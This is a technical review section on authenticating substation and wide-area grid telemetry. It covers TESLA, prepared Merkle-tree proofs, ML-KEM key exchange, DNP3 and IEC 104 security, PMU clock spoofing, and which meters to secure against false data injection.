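Digital signatures would stop one device from forging another's messages, but even elliptic-curve signatures are too slow. In *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems*, Tefek, Esiner and colleagues (2023) found that checking one such signature took about 2,500 microseconds on a cheap single-board computer, compared with 4 microseconds for an HMAC tag. The signature check alone would take up most of the 3 milliseconds allowed for a trip command.

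Cryptographers have long known how to do part of the signing before the message exists. This helps the sender, but the receiver's check stays slow. Tefek and colleagues do most of the receiver's work in advance too, which is possible because GOOSE messages vary so little. The names are fixed and the counters are predictable, so often the only unknowns are a few yes-or-no fields, such as whether a breaker is open.

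With five such fields there are 32 possible messages. The sender adds a secret random number to each one and hashes the result. It then hashes the 32 values in pairs to get 16, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. It sends the root to the receivers ahead of time, with proof of where it came from. When a breaker opens, the sender transmits the message that applies, its random number and the five other hashes that a receiver needs to recompute the root. If the result matches the root sent earlier, the message must be one of the 32 that the sender prepared. An attacker can easily guess the other 31 messages but not their random numbers, so they cannot make any of those messages match the root.

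Preparing a separate tag for every possible message and each of twenty receivers would take the sender 1,280 hash operations. Using the tree takes 103, because only the root needs a tag for each receiver. A second version authenticates the root with TESLA, which needs only one tag for all receivers, and takes 67 operations however many receivers there are. Preparing 32 messages took between 210 and 250 microseconds in both versions, and Tefek and colleagues put the check on arrival at several microseconds.

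One drawback is the extra data in each message. In the TESLA version, a message from a 32-message tree carries eight hash values, or 256 bytes, which is more than an entire unprotected GOOSE message. Tefek and colleagues reduce this by placing the most likely or most urgent messages close to the root, where four values can be enough. The sender also has to build a new tree whenever the old one expires, even if nothing has happened on the grid.

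The scheme also fails if the real message is not among those prepared. Tefek and colleagues say it could keep up with 4,000 sampled-values frames a second if the real message were always in the set, but this seems unrealistic. One current reading can take many thousands of values, and each frame typically contains eight readings. The readings are also hardest to predict during a fault, when the relay needs them most. Prepared proofs therefore suit trip commands and breaker positions much better than measurements.

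### One TESLA exchange

TESLA uses ordinary MACs and delayed key release to authenticate the sender, as a signature would. The sender tags each message using a key that nobody else has yet, and reveals the key once it is too late to forge messages with it. *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) specifies the method for internet broadcasts, which also have many receivers that shouldn't be able to impersonate the sender.

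The sender starts by choosing a random key and applying a one-way function F to it again and again:

Kᵢ = F(Kᵢ₊₁)

Anyone who has K₇ can compute K₆, but nobody can work back from K₆ to K₇. The last key the sender computes is K₀. It signs this key once, and each receiver checks the signature before the stream begins. The sender then uses the chain in the opposite order, with K₁ in the first time interval, K₂ in the second and so on. (The actual MAC key comes from Kᵢ through a second one-way function, so that no key has two uses.)

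Suppose a PMU sends 50 reports a second to a control centre, and reports take at most 20 milliseconds to arrive. Perrig and colleagues suggest making the interval, T, as long as the gap between messages or the maximum network delay, m, whichever is longer. Here both are 20 milliseconds. They set the number of intervals before the sender reveals a key at

d = ⌈2m/T⌉ + 1 = ⌈40/20⌉ + 1 = 3

where the brackets mean rounding up. The control centre also has to know how far its clock could be behind the PMU's, say 5 milliseconds at most. Interval 7 runs from 140 to 160 milliseconds.

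| Time on the PMU's clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 145 ms | The PMU sends a report with the interval number 7, a tag made with K₇, and the old key K₄ |
| 160 ms | The report arrives. The centre's clock shows 158 ms, so the PMU's can show at most 163, which is in interval 8. K₇ stays secret until interval 10, so the centre stores the report |
| 205 ms | The PMU sends a report in interval 10, which reveals K₇ |
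| 220 ms | The centre confirms that F(K₇) equals K₆, which it already has. It then recomputes the tag on the stored report and accepts it |

An attacker who sees K₇ at 205 milliseconds can make a valid tag for a false report numbered 7. But by then the centre calculates that the PMU may have reached interval 10, so it discards any new report numbered 7. If the report that reveals K₇ is lost, the centre can compute K₇ from K₈, which the next report reveals.

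The weak point is the clock. If someone set the centre's clock 20 milliseconds behind the PMU's, the centre would accept reports tagged with keys that are already public. The time signal must therefore be authenticated as well, and some navigation satellites use TESLA for this.

### Where the delay matters

In the example, the centre accepts the report 75 milliseconds after the PMU sent it. This delay makes no practical difference to a state estimator that runs every minute or to SCADA readings that arrive every few seconds. It matters more to a controller that damps power oscillations. For an oscillation that repeats every two seconds, 75 milliseconds is 13.5 degrees of the cycle, and the controller's designers would have to compensate for it.

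TESLA is too slow for a trip command. Suppose the substation network delivers every message within 1 millisecond. With 1-millisecond intervals, d is again 3, so the sender reveals the key between 2 and 3 milliseconds after the command, and the key may take another millisecond to arrive. That uses most or all of the 3 milliseconds allowed for the entire transfer. Shorter intervals hardly help, because a smaller T requires a larger d, and the wait is always at least twice the maximum network delay.

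Sampled values look more promising, but network congestion is a problem. Tefek and colleagues estimate that TESLA would add at least 250 microseconds at 4,000 frames a second, assuming perfect clocks, no network delay and a wait of one interval. Perrig and colleagues explain that one interval is not enough on a real network, because a frame sent at the end of an interval would arrive after the sender had begun to reveal the key. Two intervals take 500 microseconds, which a relay that takes 20 milliseconds to recognise a fault could perhaps tolerate. But the delay has to allow for the worst congestion, because the relay must discard even genuine frames that arrive too late. Congestion is most likely just after a fault, when many devices report at once, so engineers would have to choose between a long delay on every frame and losing frames during faults.

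A relay could also use both methods. Perrig and colleagues describe adding a group tag to each TESLA message so that receivers can immediately reject anything from outside the group. They propose this to stop an attacker from filling a receiver's memory with false messages that await their keys. In a substation, the relay could act on the group tag at once and complete the TESLA check a few milliseconds later. A group member's forgery could still open a breaker, but the TESLA check would expose it before operators drew conclusions from the false currents.

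However, an investigator could not treat the stored messages as proof of who sent them, because once a TESLA key is public, anyone can make tags with it, including whoever keeps the log. Proving the sender to a third party requires a signature.

### What ages and what doesn't

Relays and merging units commonly stay in service for 15 or 20 years, a long time for a cryptographic method to remain safe. Some of the methods used in a substation age faster than others.

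| Task | Usual method | Main long-term threat |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging each message | HMAC or AES-GMAC | None known that would break the full algorithms |
| Delivering the group key | Encryption with the long-term key | Theft of the long-term key |
| Establishing the long-term key | RSA or elliptic curves | Quantum computers; for short RSA keys, ordinary ones |
| Checking new firmware | RSA or elliptic-curve signature | The same |

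RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a related problem. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both with Shor's algorithm. No such shortcut is known for HMAC or AES-GMAC. The best general quantum search would reduce the work of finding a 128-bit key to about 2⁶⁴ steps, most of which would have to run one after another.

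Tags are also less vulnerable than encrypted secrets to an attacker who records traffic now and breaks the cryptography later. An encrypted message may still be worth reading in ten years, but the key to a ten-year-old measurement stream is useless if the devices have since changed keys. The exception is the long-term key. If an attacker records the exchange that established it and later breaks the RSA or elliptic-curve step, every group key that the centre has sent under it becomes readable, including the current one. A utility that moves to newer cryptography should therefore replace its long-term keys as well, even if nobody has stolen them.

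### Replacing the first exchange with ML-KEM

Hussain and colleagues keep the message tags and replace only the first phase of key distribution. They use ML-KEM, a method standardised by NIST, the US standards institute. ML-KEM lets one party send another a secret that only the holder of a private key can recover. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

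The centre begins by generating an ML-KEM key pair and a master secret. When an engineer registers a device, the centre hashes the device's identity together with the master secret and gives the device the result, S, over a secure offline channel. The remaining steps can take place on an open network:

1. The device uses the centre's public key to create a fresh secret, K, and a ciphertext that contains it. It also hashes S with a random number to get a second value, γ.
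2. It sends its identity, the ciphertext, the random number and a tag. It computes the tag with K over its identity, the random number and γ.
3. The centre recovers K from the ciphertext, recomputes γ and checks the tag, which only a device that has S could have made.
4. Both sides hash K, γ and the identity into a session key. The centre returns a tag made with this key, which shows the device that it is talking to the real centre.

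On the same Raspberry Pi computers as before, the ML-KEM operations took the following times in microseconds.

| Version | Generating keys | Creating the secret | Recovering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 43.6 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 76.3 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 97.6 | 104.6 | 113.5 |

ML-KEM is fast enough for this use. Even the slowest operation takes less than half the time between two ordinary sampled-values frames, and a device performs the exchange only when it needs a new long-term key. Message size is a minor obstacle because the device would have to split the 1,568-byte ciphertext of ML-KEM-1024 to fit standard Ethernet frames, which hold 1,500 bytes each.

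The session key depends on both K and S, which gives some protection if one is compromised. An attacker who broke ML-KEM would recover K but would still lack γ. An attacker who stole S from a device could impersonate it from then on, but could not work out the session keys for exchanges recorded earlier. Theft of the master secret would be worse, because the thief could compute S for every registered device. Hussain and colleagues checked the protocol with a mathematical proof and with an automated tool, which reported no way for an attacker on the network to break it, but neither check covers a break-in at the centre.

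ML-KEM does not stop one group member from forging another's messages, since all members still receive the same group key. It also does not produce signatures, so signing TESLA's first key and the device's firmware would require a separate post-quantum method.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number with the help of AI coding agents. The public record was 829 bits from 2020 until that month. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and did not need a new mathematical method. Weis said 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of such processors.

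This matters for old equipment because a device designed in 2010, when Fuloria and colleagues still considered 1,024-bit keys prudent, could easily be in service today. NIST stopped approving such keys for new signatures after 2013, and 2,048 bits has since been the usual minimum. By NIST's standard comparison of key strengths, a 2,048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit one. The September result is a good reason to find and replace 1,024-bit keys, but it provides little evidence about the security of longer ones.

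On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They describe the weaknesses as mathematical and say that they pose no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share them. They name no algorithms, so the statement is not evidence that RSA, elliptic curves or any particular grid protocol is broken. Three days earlier, US security agencies had said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

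In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems on which ML-KEM relies. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break ML-KEM-512, the weakest version, and older attacks need less computation. Cryptographers are worried because the algorithm exploits the same structure that makes ML-KEM efficient, and they expect improvements. CIRG still advises continuing the move to post-quantum methods, at the highest security level each application can support, and encourages combining them with methods that have a different mathematical basis. There is little reason to choose ML-KEM-512 over ML-KEM-1024 for a substation device, because the stronger version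 would add only about 56 microseconds to an exchange.

The message tags have held up well this year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved attack on AES, but only on a version with some of its rounds of scrambling removed, whereas AES-GMAC uses the full cipher.

### Equipment that cannot change

Firmware is probably the hardest part of the change. Many devices check new firmware against a public key that the manufacturer built in at the factory. An attacker who worked out the matching private key could sign malicious firmware for every device that relies on that public key. A merging unit running such firmware would send false measurements with valid tags, however it had received its group key. Firmware signatures therefore deserve attention before the tags on individual messages.

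The US National Security Agency set the same priority in its advice of December 2026. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency wants owners to list where they use public-key cryptography, put quantum-resistant firmware signatures first, and buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for later algorithms. The agency also expects that some installed hardware will need replacing. Its advice is for national security systems and does not bind ordinary utilities, but a utility that buys relays to last until the 2040s has the same problem.

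Few organisations have got far with the change. gHale quotes the head of Artemis, a security company, as saying that 95 per cent of its customers' certificates still use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. Those customers may include few utilities, which probably have a harder task. An internet company can update its servers remotely, but engineers often can't work on a protection relay until they can take the line out of service and test the relay afterwards.

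Tefek and colleagues mention that if a device works well but cannot run new cryptography, engineers can install a small computer in front of it to make and check tags on its behalf. When the cryptography changes, they can update or replace that computer instead of replacing the device early. The cable between the two stays unprotected, so they should be in the same locked cabinet.

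## Authenticating long-distance telemetry and clock signals

Authentication can take longer once readings leave the substation. A control centre that collects SCADA readings every few seconds can easily wait 10 milliseconds for a signature. The harder problems are slow radio links, thousands of remote sites and old devices that cannot store a key.

Much of the SCADA traffic on power grids uses either DNP3, which is common in North America, or IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104), which is common in Europe. In its basic form, neither protocol lets the receiver verify who sent a message, so an attacker on the network can alter a voltage reading on its way to the control centre.

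### DNP3 Secure Authentication

DNP3 Secure Authentication is an optional extension that adds MACs to selected messages. It works between two programs, the master in the control centre and the outstation in the RTU or relay at the remote site. *All About Eve* (Rosborough, Gordon and Waldron, 2019) describes what happens when the master orders a breaker to open. The outstation holds the order and sends back a challenge. The master answers with an HMAC tag made with a shared session key, and the outstation operates the breaker only if the tag is valid. Each challenge is different, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.

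The challenge and its answer add two messages to every command. If each message takes 300 milliseconds, which Rosborough and colleagues consider normal in industrial networks, the command takes 0.6 seconds longer. In a faster variant called Aggressive Mode, the master attaches the tag to the original command, so no challenge is needed.

The two ends renew these session keys automatically, but they rely on a longer-lived key that engineers usually install by hand. As a rule of thumb for industrial equipment, Rosborough and colleagues suggest assuming that, without an automated system, a device will keep the same key from commissioning until the end of its life.

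Protection against false data injection depends on which messages carry authentication tags. The messages that the standard requires to have tags are all requests from the master to the outstation, whereas readings go the other way. In 2013 NIST described the option to authenticate only "critical" messages, such as commands, rather than all messages as a way to accommodate older equipment. A utility that protects only commands stops false orders to its breakers but leaves its readings open to alteration. To protect the readings, engineers must configure the master to require tags on the outstation's replies, which adds traffic.

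At the control centre, the protection ends at the master. Version 5 of the extension tried to authenticate individual operators by giving each one a key. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019) explains that the master had to know all the keys, so it could impersonate any operator. The DNP3 committee decided to drop the feature from version 6. The extension would not have stopped the 2015 attack in Ukraine, because the master would have added valid tags to the intruders' commands.

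### TLS and IEC 62351-5

The IEC 62351 series recommends securing IEC 104 with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic (Mashima, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Cybersecurity for Modern Smart Grid Against Emerging Threats*). The RTU and the control centre check each other's certificates and agree on fresh keys. They then encrypt and authenticate everything they send, so readings get the same protection as commands.

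This protection ends where the TLS connection ends. If the RTU runs TLS itself, its readings are protected as far as the control centre's communication server. Often a gateway at the edge of the substation makes the connection for the devices behind it. An attacker inside the substation can then change a reading before it reaches the gateway, and the control centre will receive the false value over a secure connection.

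Another part of the series, IEC 62351-5, puts authentication inside the IEC 104 messages, much as DNP3 Secure Authentication does. The authentication tags pass unchanged through modems and routers, and they work on older serial lines where TLS can't run. But if a data concentrator combines readings from several RTUs into a new message, it has to create a new tag, and the control centre can verify only that the message came from the concentrator.

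There is a good argument for using both message tags and TLS. With tags alone, an outstation has to interpret part of a stranger's message before it can reject it, and a flaw in its DNP3 or IEC 104 software may let the attacker in at that point. TLS rejects strangers earlier, using software that far more people have tested. Its main drawback is that encryption hides messages from intrusion detection tools, many of which need to read them. Sen (2022), in *On Specification-based Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, also warns that IEC 62351's measures can overload small field devices and delay their messages. The delay probably matters little for SCADA readings, but an old processor may be unable to run TLS.

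### PMU streams

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) usually send their data in the IEEE C37.118 format. A phasor data concentrator, which collects streams from many PMUs, starts a stream by sending a PMU a command. The PMU replies with a description of its measurements and then sends data frames, each with an identification number, a timestamp and a checksum (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026, *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*). The checksum detects accidental errors, but computing it requires no key, so an attacker who changes a measured angle can replace the checksum too.

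False PMU data can quickly cause harm when controllers use them to damp oscillations between distant parts of the grid. Haider, Mali and colleagues simulated such a controller on 39-bus and 118-bus grids in *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026). An attacker who could falsify the data for both this controller and automatic generation control pushed the frequency 0.5 Hz from normal, enough to trigger protection relays. This took less than half the time needed by an attacker who could falsify only the generation control data.

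The simplest remedy is to keep the PMU's data format and send the data through an encrypted tunnel, usually with IPsec, which protects all IP traffic between two gateways. Newer formats include authentication. IEC 61850-90-5 adapts sampled values for wide-area networks and adds a tag to each message, computed with a shared group key. IEEE 2664, a streaming protocol published in 2024, can run over TLS.

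| Method | What it authenticates | Where protection ends | Who can still falsify readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Messages the utility selects | DNP3 software in outstation and master | Anyone on the path, if only commands have tags |
| IEC 104 over TLS | Everything on the connection | The two devices that run TLS | Anyone who controls the wiring or devices behind them |
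| IPsec tunnel | All traffic between two gateways | The gateways | Anyone on the local network behind a gateway |
| C37.118 alone | Nothing | Nowhere protected | Anyone on the path |
| IEC 61850-90-5 | Each PMU message, with a group key | The PMU and its subscribers | Any subscriber that holds the key |

Large measurement systems often have local concentrators that report to a regional one. The regional concentrator then relies on the local ones to check the original streams, whichever of these methods the PMUs use.

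### Security devices in front of old equipment

Tefek and colleagues mention add-on security devices, which a utility can install for an RTU that has no built-in cryptography. Such a device, called a bump in the wire, authenticates and usually encrypts the RTU's traffic to the control centre.

The unprotected cable between the RTU and this device may be acceptable inside a guarded substation, but much distribution equipment sits in unattended roadside cabinets. Rosborough and colleagues point out that someone who breaks into a cabinet can replace the outstation with another device. The security device would then protect the intruder's false readings as they travel to the control centre, and might also give the intruder a way into the centre's systems.

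Building the security into the outstation removes the exposed cable. Rosborough and colleagues estimate that it can also cut hardware costs by half or more where every outstation would otherwise need its own security device. The saving is smaller if the cabinet needs a communication gateway anyway. The estimate is only a rough guide, because two of the three authors work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes grid equipment. Replacing or upgrading old devices is also expensive. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators told CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that adding secure communication to a component can cost as much as the component originally did. Some also had to pay licence fees.

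Exelon, a large American utility company, has tried both IPsec and DNP3 Secure Authentication. IPsec proved reliable on thousands of devices. Exelon needed fewer alarms and physical safeguards where IPsec ran inside the outstation than where it ran in a separate box. However, a single device with a network round-trip time above 3 seconds could disrupt service.

The trial of DNP3 Secure Authentication at Exelon's subsidiary Pepco went less smoothly. Pepco installed about 100 outstations on four networks with radio links. Manufacturers had done little testing with each other's equipment, and most supported only one version of the extension, and versions 2 and 5 are incompatible. On one network, 20 to 40 outstations shared a connection, and the master authenticated every command, which took several extra packets. When communication became erratic, the master kept retrying. The repeated messages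 crowded out other outstations, whose failures caused more retries. Rosborough and colleagues concluded that the system should have made fewer attempts and that engineers need to tune the settings to each network.

Mashima and colleagues describe two research designs that go beyond a simple pair of boxes. F-pro puts a small box in front of each piece of equipment along a message's route. Each box adds to a chain of cryptographic evidence, so the last one can check both the sender and the route. It could, for example, reject a command that had not passed through the substation gateway. vBump doesn't require a box for every device. Instead, the network switches are configured to send all traffic through one central server, which can check and authenticate it. This is probably cheaper, but the cable from each device to its switch stays exposed, and a server failure could interrupt all communication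 between the devices.

### How many links are protected

For *Missed Opportunities* (2022), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues scanned the entire IPv4 internet in 2021 for devices using industrial protocols. They found 4,484 devices that offered IEC 104 without TLS and one that offered it over TLS. For DNP3, they found 503 without TLS and five with it.

A scan of this kind misses private networks, which carry most utility telemetry. Owners who leave an RTU reachable from the open internet are probably less careful than average, so adoption on private networks may well be higher. TLS also doesn't guarantee good protection. Across the ten industrial protocols in the study, 42 per cent of hosts with TLS had security deficits, such as outdated versions or missing access control.

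Other evidence also suggests that adoption is low. According to MeriTalk, CISA said in February 2026 that secure versions of industrial protocols had existed for over two decades but that barriers had prevented their wide adoption. Many of the operators it interviewed, in energy and four other sectors, struggled with certificates as well as cost. Field staff usually manage the devices while security staff manage the certificates, so renewals can be missed, and operators feared that an expired certificate would make a device drop a critical safety message. Some considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later. As with expired group keys, that seems a sensible compromise, because the device's key is most likely still secret.

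Many operators also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, and worried that this would keep them from monitoring their networks. CISA advises them to authenticate messages broadly and encrypt only where they need secrecy, such as for passwords.

### What the rules require

In North America, the main rule on telemetry between sites is CIP-012, a mandatory standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its second version took effect on 1 July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), and will take effect in British Columbia on 1 October 2027, according to WECC's *CIP-012-2_BC*.

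NERC's *CIP-012-2* requires owners of control centres to have a plan for protecting real-time data they send to other control centres. The plan must address unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification and loss of communication, the last of which is new in this version. The standard does not prescribe cryptography, and NERC's examples of acceptable methods include encryption and physical restrictions on access to unencrypted parts of the network.

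CIP-012 does not cover the ordinary link from a substation to its control centre. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-012-2* (2023) explains that the standard was not intended to regulate normal RTU traffic, which may use older technology and protocols. A control centre can therefore comply fully with CIP-012 while passing on to its neighbours a reading that an attacker falsified on that link.

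Another NERC standard, CIP-003-11, addresses coordinated attacks on many smaller sites. It adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login information in transit and detect malicious communications (Federal Register, 2026). These controls would make it harder to break into a site, but they don't authenticate sensor readings.

### How a clock error becomes an angle error

A PMU can send a correctly authenticated reading that is still wrong because its clock is wrong. At grid frequency f, a clock error of Δt changes the reported angle by

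angle error = 360° × f × Δt

At 60 Hz, a timing error of one microsecond shifts the measured phase angle by 0.0216 degrees. The usual accuracy limit for phasor measurement units (PMUs) is a total vector error of 1 per cent. This error is the distance between the true and reported phasors (the voltage or current drawn as an arrow with a length and an angle), divided by the length of the true one. If only the angle is wrong, by δ, the total vector error is 2 sin(δ/2), which reaches 1 per cent at 0.573 degrees. This corresponds to a timing error of about 26.5 microseconds at 60 Hz, or 31.8 at 50 Hz.

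Even an error within this limit can distort calculated power flows. With steady voltages, the flow on a line is roughly proportional to the sine of the angle difference between its ends. The last column of the table shows how much a clock error at one end would raise the calculated flow on a line with a true angle difference of 5 degrees.

| Clock error at 60 Hz | Angle error | Total vector error | Error in calculated flow |
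|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 0.0216° | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 26.5 µs | 0.573° | 1% | 11% |
| 100 µs | 2.16° | 3.8% | 43% |
| 1 ms | 21.6° | 37% | 414% |

El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe an experiment in which false GPS signals shifted a PMU's timestamps. They report that a shift of a few microseconds was enough to exceed the accuracy limit. By the calculation above, this would be true only if other errors had already used almost all of the allowance. The experiment is still good evidence that a PMU can follow a false time signal. The researchers warned that this could lead to unnecessary control actions.

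If the PMU also measures the current in the line, the control centre can check for a clock error. The power calculated from the voltage and current at one end depends on the angle between them, which a clock error doesn't change because it shifts both equally. If the line carried 100 MW, a clock error of 26.5 microseconds would leave this result at 100 MW, but the calculation from the angles at the two ends would give 111 MW. Wrong data about the line could also make the two results differ, so engineers would first have to learn how much they normally differ.

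### Counterfeit and re-broadcast satellite signals

A satellite receiver works out its position and the error of its own clock from the arrival times of several signals. For satellite i, ignoring smaller corrections, it measures

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where ρᵢ is the apparent distance, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. With four satellites it can solve for the three coordinates of x and for b.

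In a spoofing attack, a transmitter imitates the satellites' signals closely enough that the receiver follows it instead. The genuine signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so the false ones need little power. If all the false signals are late by the same amount, the receiver calculates the correct position but the wrong time. A receiver in a substation can detect a careless attacker by comparing its calculated position with its known one, but this check would not reveal a uniform delay.

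Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no authentication. Europe's Galileo system has offered authenticated navigation messages as an operational service since July 2025. It uses TESLA, so an attacker can no longer forge a satellite's position or clock data. This helps only if the receiver supports the service and does not also take its time from unauthenticated satellites.

Galileo's tags authenticate a message's content but not its arrival time, so an attacker can receive the genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly later with the tags intact. The receiver needs the approximate time to reject messages whose keys are already public, but the usual tolerance is 30 seconds, more than a million times the 26.5-microsecond error that would put a PMU outside its accuracy limit. Authentication therefore stops simple counterfeits, but the receiver needs another source of time to detect a short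 delay.

### Authenticated time over a network

Computers commonly set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). An extension called Network Time Security lets them verify that the time came unaltered from the right server. NTP is typically accurate to milliseconds over long distances, which is good enough for SCADA timestamps and for the rough time that a Galileo receiver needs. It is not accurate enough for a PMU, because a one-millisecond error shifts the measured phase angle by 21.6 degrees at 60 Hz.

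The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) can be accurate to less than a microsecond if the network equipment supports it, and its 2019 edition includes optional authentication. In its basic exchange, the master clock sends a message at t₁, which arrives at t₂ on the local clock. The local clock replies at t₃, and the reply reaches the master at t₄. The local clock then estimates its own error as

offset = [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2

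The calculation assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. Suppose they take 100 microseconds each way and the local clock is exactly right. If an attacker delays the first message by 53 microseconds, the calculated offset is (153 − 100)/2, or 26.5 microseconds, and adjusting the clock by that amount makes it wrong. Both messages still pass authentication because the attacker hasn't changed their contents.

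Checking the total travel time, which rises from 200 to 253 microseconds in the example, can limit the damage. An attacker who can only add delay can shift the clock by at most half the increase in the total. If the local clock rejects exchanges that take more than 10 microseconds longer than normal, the attacker can shift it by at most 5 microseconds, or 0.108 degrees at 60 Hz. A 10-microsecond limit is practical on a dedicated fibre with a fixed route, but ordinary congestion on a shared network would probably exceed it often.

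### Comparing independent clocks

A substation can also compare the satellite time with a good local oscillator. A typical oven-controlled quartz oscillator, which keeps its crystal at a constant temperature, might drift by about 5 microseconds a day, and a rubidium atomic clock by about 1. False satellite signals that moved the time by one microsecond a minute would exceed the PMU's limit in less than half an hour, but they would add 1,440 microseconds a day, which would be obvious against either oscillator. An attacker who stayed within the quartz oscillator's normal drift would need more than five days to exceed the limit.

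This works only if the oscillator runs freely during the comparison. Many substation clocks continually adjust their oscillator to the satellite signal so that it keeps good time if the signal disappears. A gradual attack on the signal would then pull the oscillator away from the true time as well. The clock can guard against this by recording its corrections and raising an alarm when they become larger than the oscillator's normal drift could explain.

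A substation needs a third clock to tell which of two disagreeing clocks is wrong, and the comparison is reliable only if the same attack can't reach two of the three. A GPS receiver and a Galileo receiver on the same roof are a poor combination, because a single nearby transmitter could feed both false signals. PTP over fibre from a master clock in another city is a better second source alongside the satellite receiver, particularly if that master has its own atomic clock. The substation's free-running oscillator can serve as the third. If the comparison identifies a false satellite signal, the substation can continue on the other two clocks. This matters because some relays stop providing protection when they lose their time source.

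## What authentication cannot prove, and which sensors to secure first

A valid tag proves that a reading came from someone who holds the key and that nobody changed it on the way. If the tag covers a counter or timestamp that the receiver checks, the receiver can also rule out a replay. The tag doesn't prove that the device is uncompromised, that the sensor is undisturbed or that the reading is accurate.

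Of the four attackers described earlier, authentication stops only the network attacker, who has no key, from getting a false reading accepted. The device attacker can give any false reading a valid tag. The physical and clock attackers don't need a key, because an uncompromised merging unit or PMU will tag the wrong value for them.

Hussain and colleagues still regard cryptography as the foundation because it gives a definite result for every packet. Detectors that look for suspicious values sometimes miss attacks or raise false alarms, particularly in conditions absent from their training data. But Hussain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a protection system could fail to detect coordinated, physically consistent false sampled values. The experimenters recommended using trusted independent channels and comparing the readings inside the relay.

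If a utility authenticates the right meters, state estimation can also use their readings to expose false values from unauthenticated meters.

### How trusted readings expose false ones

A stealthy injection changes the readings by a = Hc, where c is the false shift in the estimated angles. Suppose the attacker can't change the readings in some secured set S, and let H_S be the rows of H that belong to those meters. To stay hidden, the attacker now has to find a shift that leaves all the secured readings as they are:

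H_S c = 0

If H_S has full column rank, meaning that the secured readings alone determine every angle, the only solution is c = 0, so the attacker can't shift the estimate without leaving a residual. If H_S has a lower rank, some nonzero c satisfies the equation, and the attacker can produce that shift by changing only unsecured meters. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues showed on this basis in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) that protecting a basic measurement set is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set contains just enough readings to determine all the unknowns, so a grid with n unknown angles needs n secured readings.

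In the three-bus grid, the row for P12 is (−1, 0). Securing P12 alone prevents any hidden shift in θ2 but not in θ3, so the attacker can still raise P13 and P23 by 0.1 each. Securing P13 as well adds the row (0, −1), which prevents a hidden shift in θ3. The attacker can then change only P23, and raising it by 0.1 leaves a residual of 0.058.

A residual doesn't always cause an alarm. With the 5 per cent threshold used earlier and otherwise perfect readings, the attacker could change P23 by up to 3.4 times the meters' typical error without causing one. If that error is 0.01, the change could be 0.034, which would move each estimated angle by about 0.011 radians. The operator can avoid this shift by estimating the angles from the secured readings alone. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) explains that such an estimate can validate the one from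 all the meters. The estimate from secured readings is less precise because it averages out less noise, and in the three-bus grid the typical error in each angle would be 22 per cent larger than with all three meters.

The proof assumes more protection for a secured meter than a MAC can provide. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) assumes that attackers can't inject any false data into a secured meter's reading, and mentions guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communication as ways to prevent it. A MAC is enough if the only threat is a network attacker. Otherwise, the utility also has to protect the device, its wiring and, for a PMU, its clock.

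### How many meters, and which ones

Securing any two meters is enough in the three-bus grid, but in a larger grid the choice matters. If the utility secures only flow meters, the lines they measure must connect every bus to the reference bus. Securing the meters on all three sides of a triangle uses one more meter than necessary and leaves any bus outside the triangle unprotected.

Bi and Zhang used this property to find the smallest number of meters that would protect a chosen group of buses. They tested their method on a standard 57-bus grid with 80 meters and 56 unknown angles. The table gives averages over 50 random choices of buses, except for the last row, which follows from the proof.

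| Angles to protect | Meters to secure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 |
| 9 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 34.6 |
| 29 | 40.7 |
| 49 | 51.8 |
| All 56 | 56 |

Protecting a single bus takes almost nine meters because its angle is measured relative to the reference bus, which may be several lines away. Once a secured path exists, protecting another bus near it takes only a meter or two. A secured PMU measures the angle at its bus directly, so it has the same effect as a secured flow meter on a line running straight to the reference bus.

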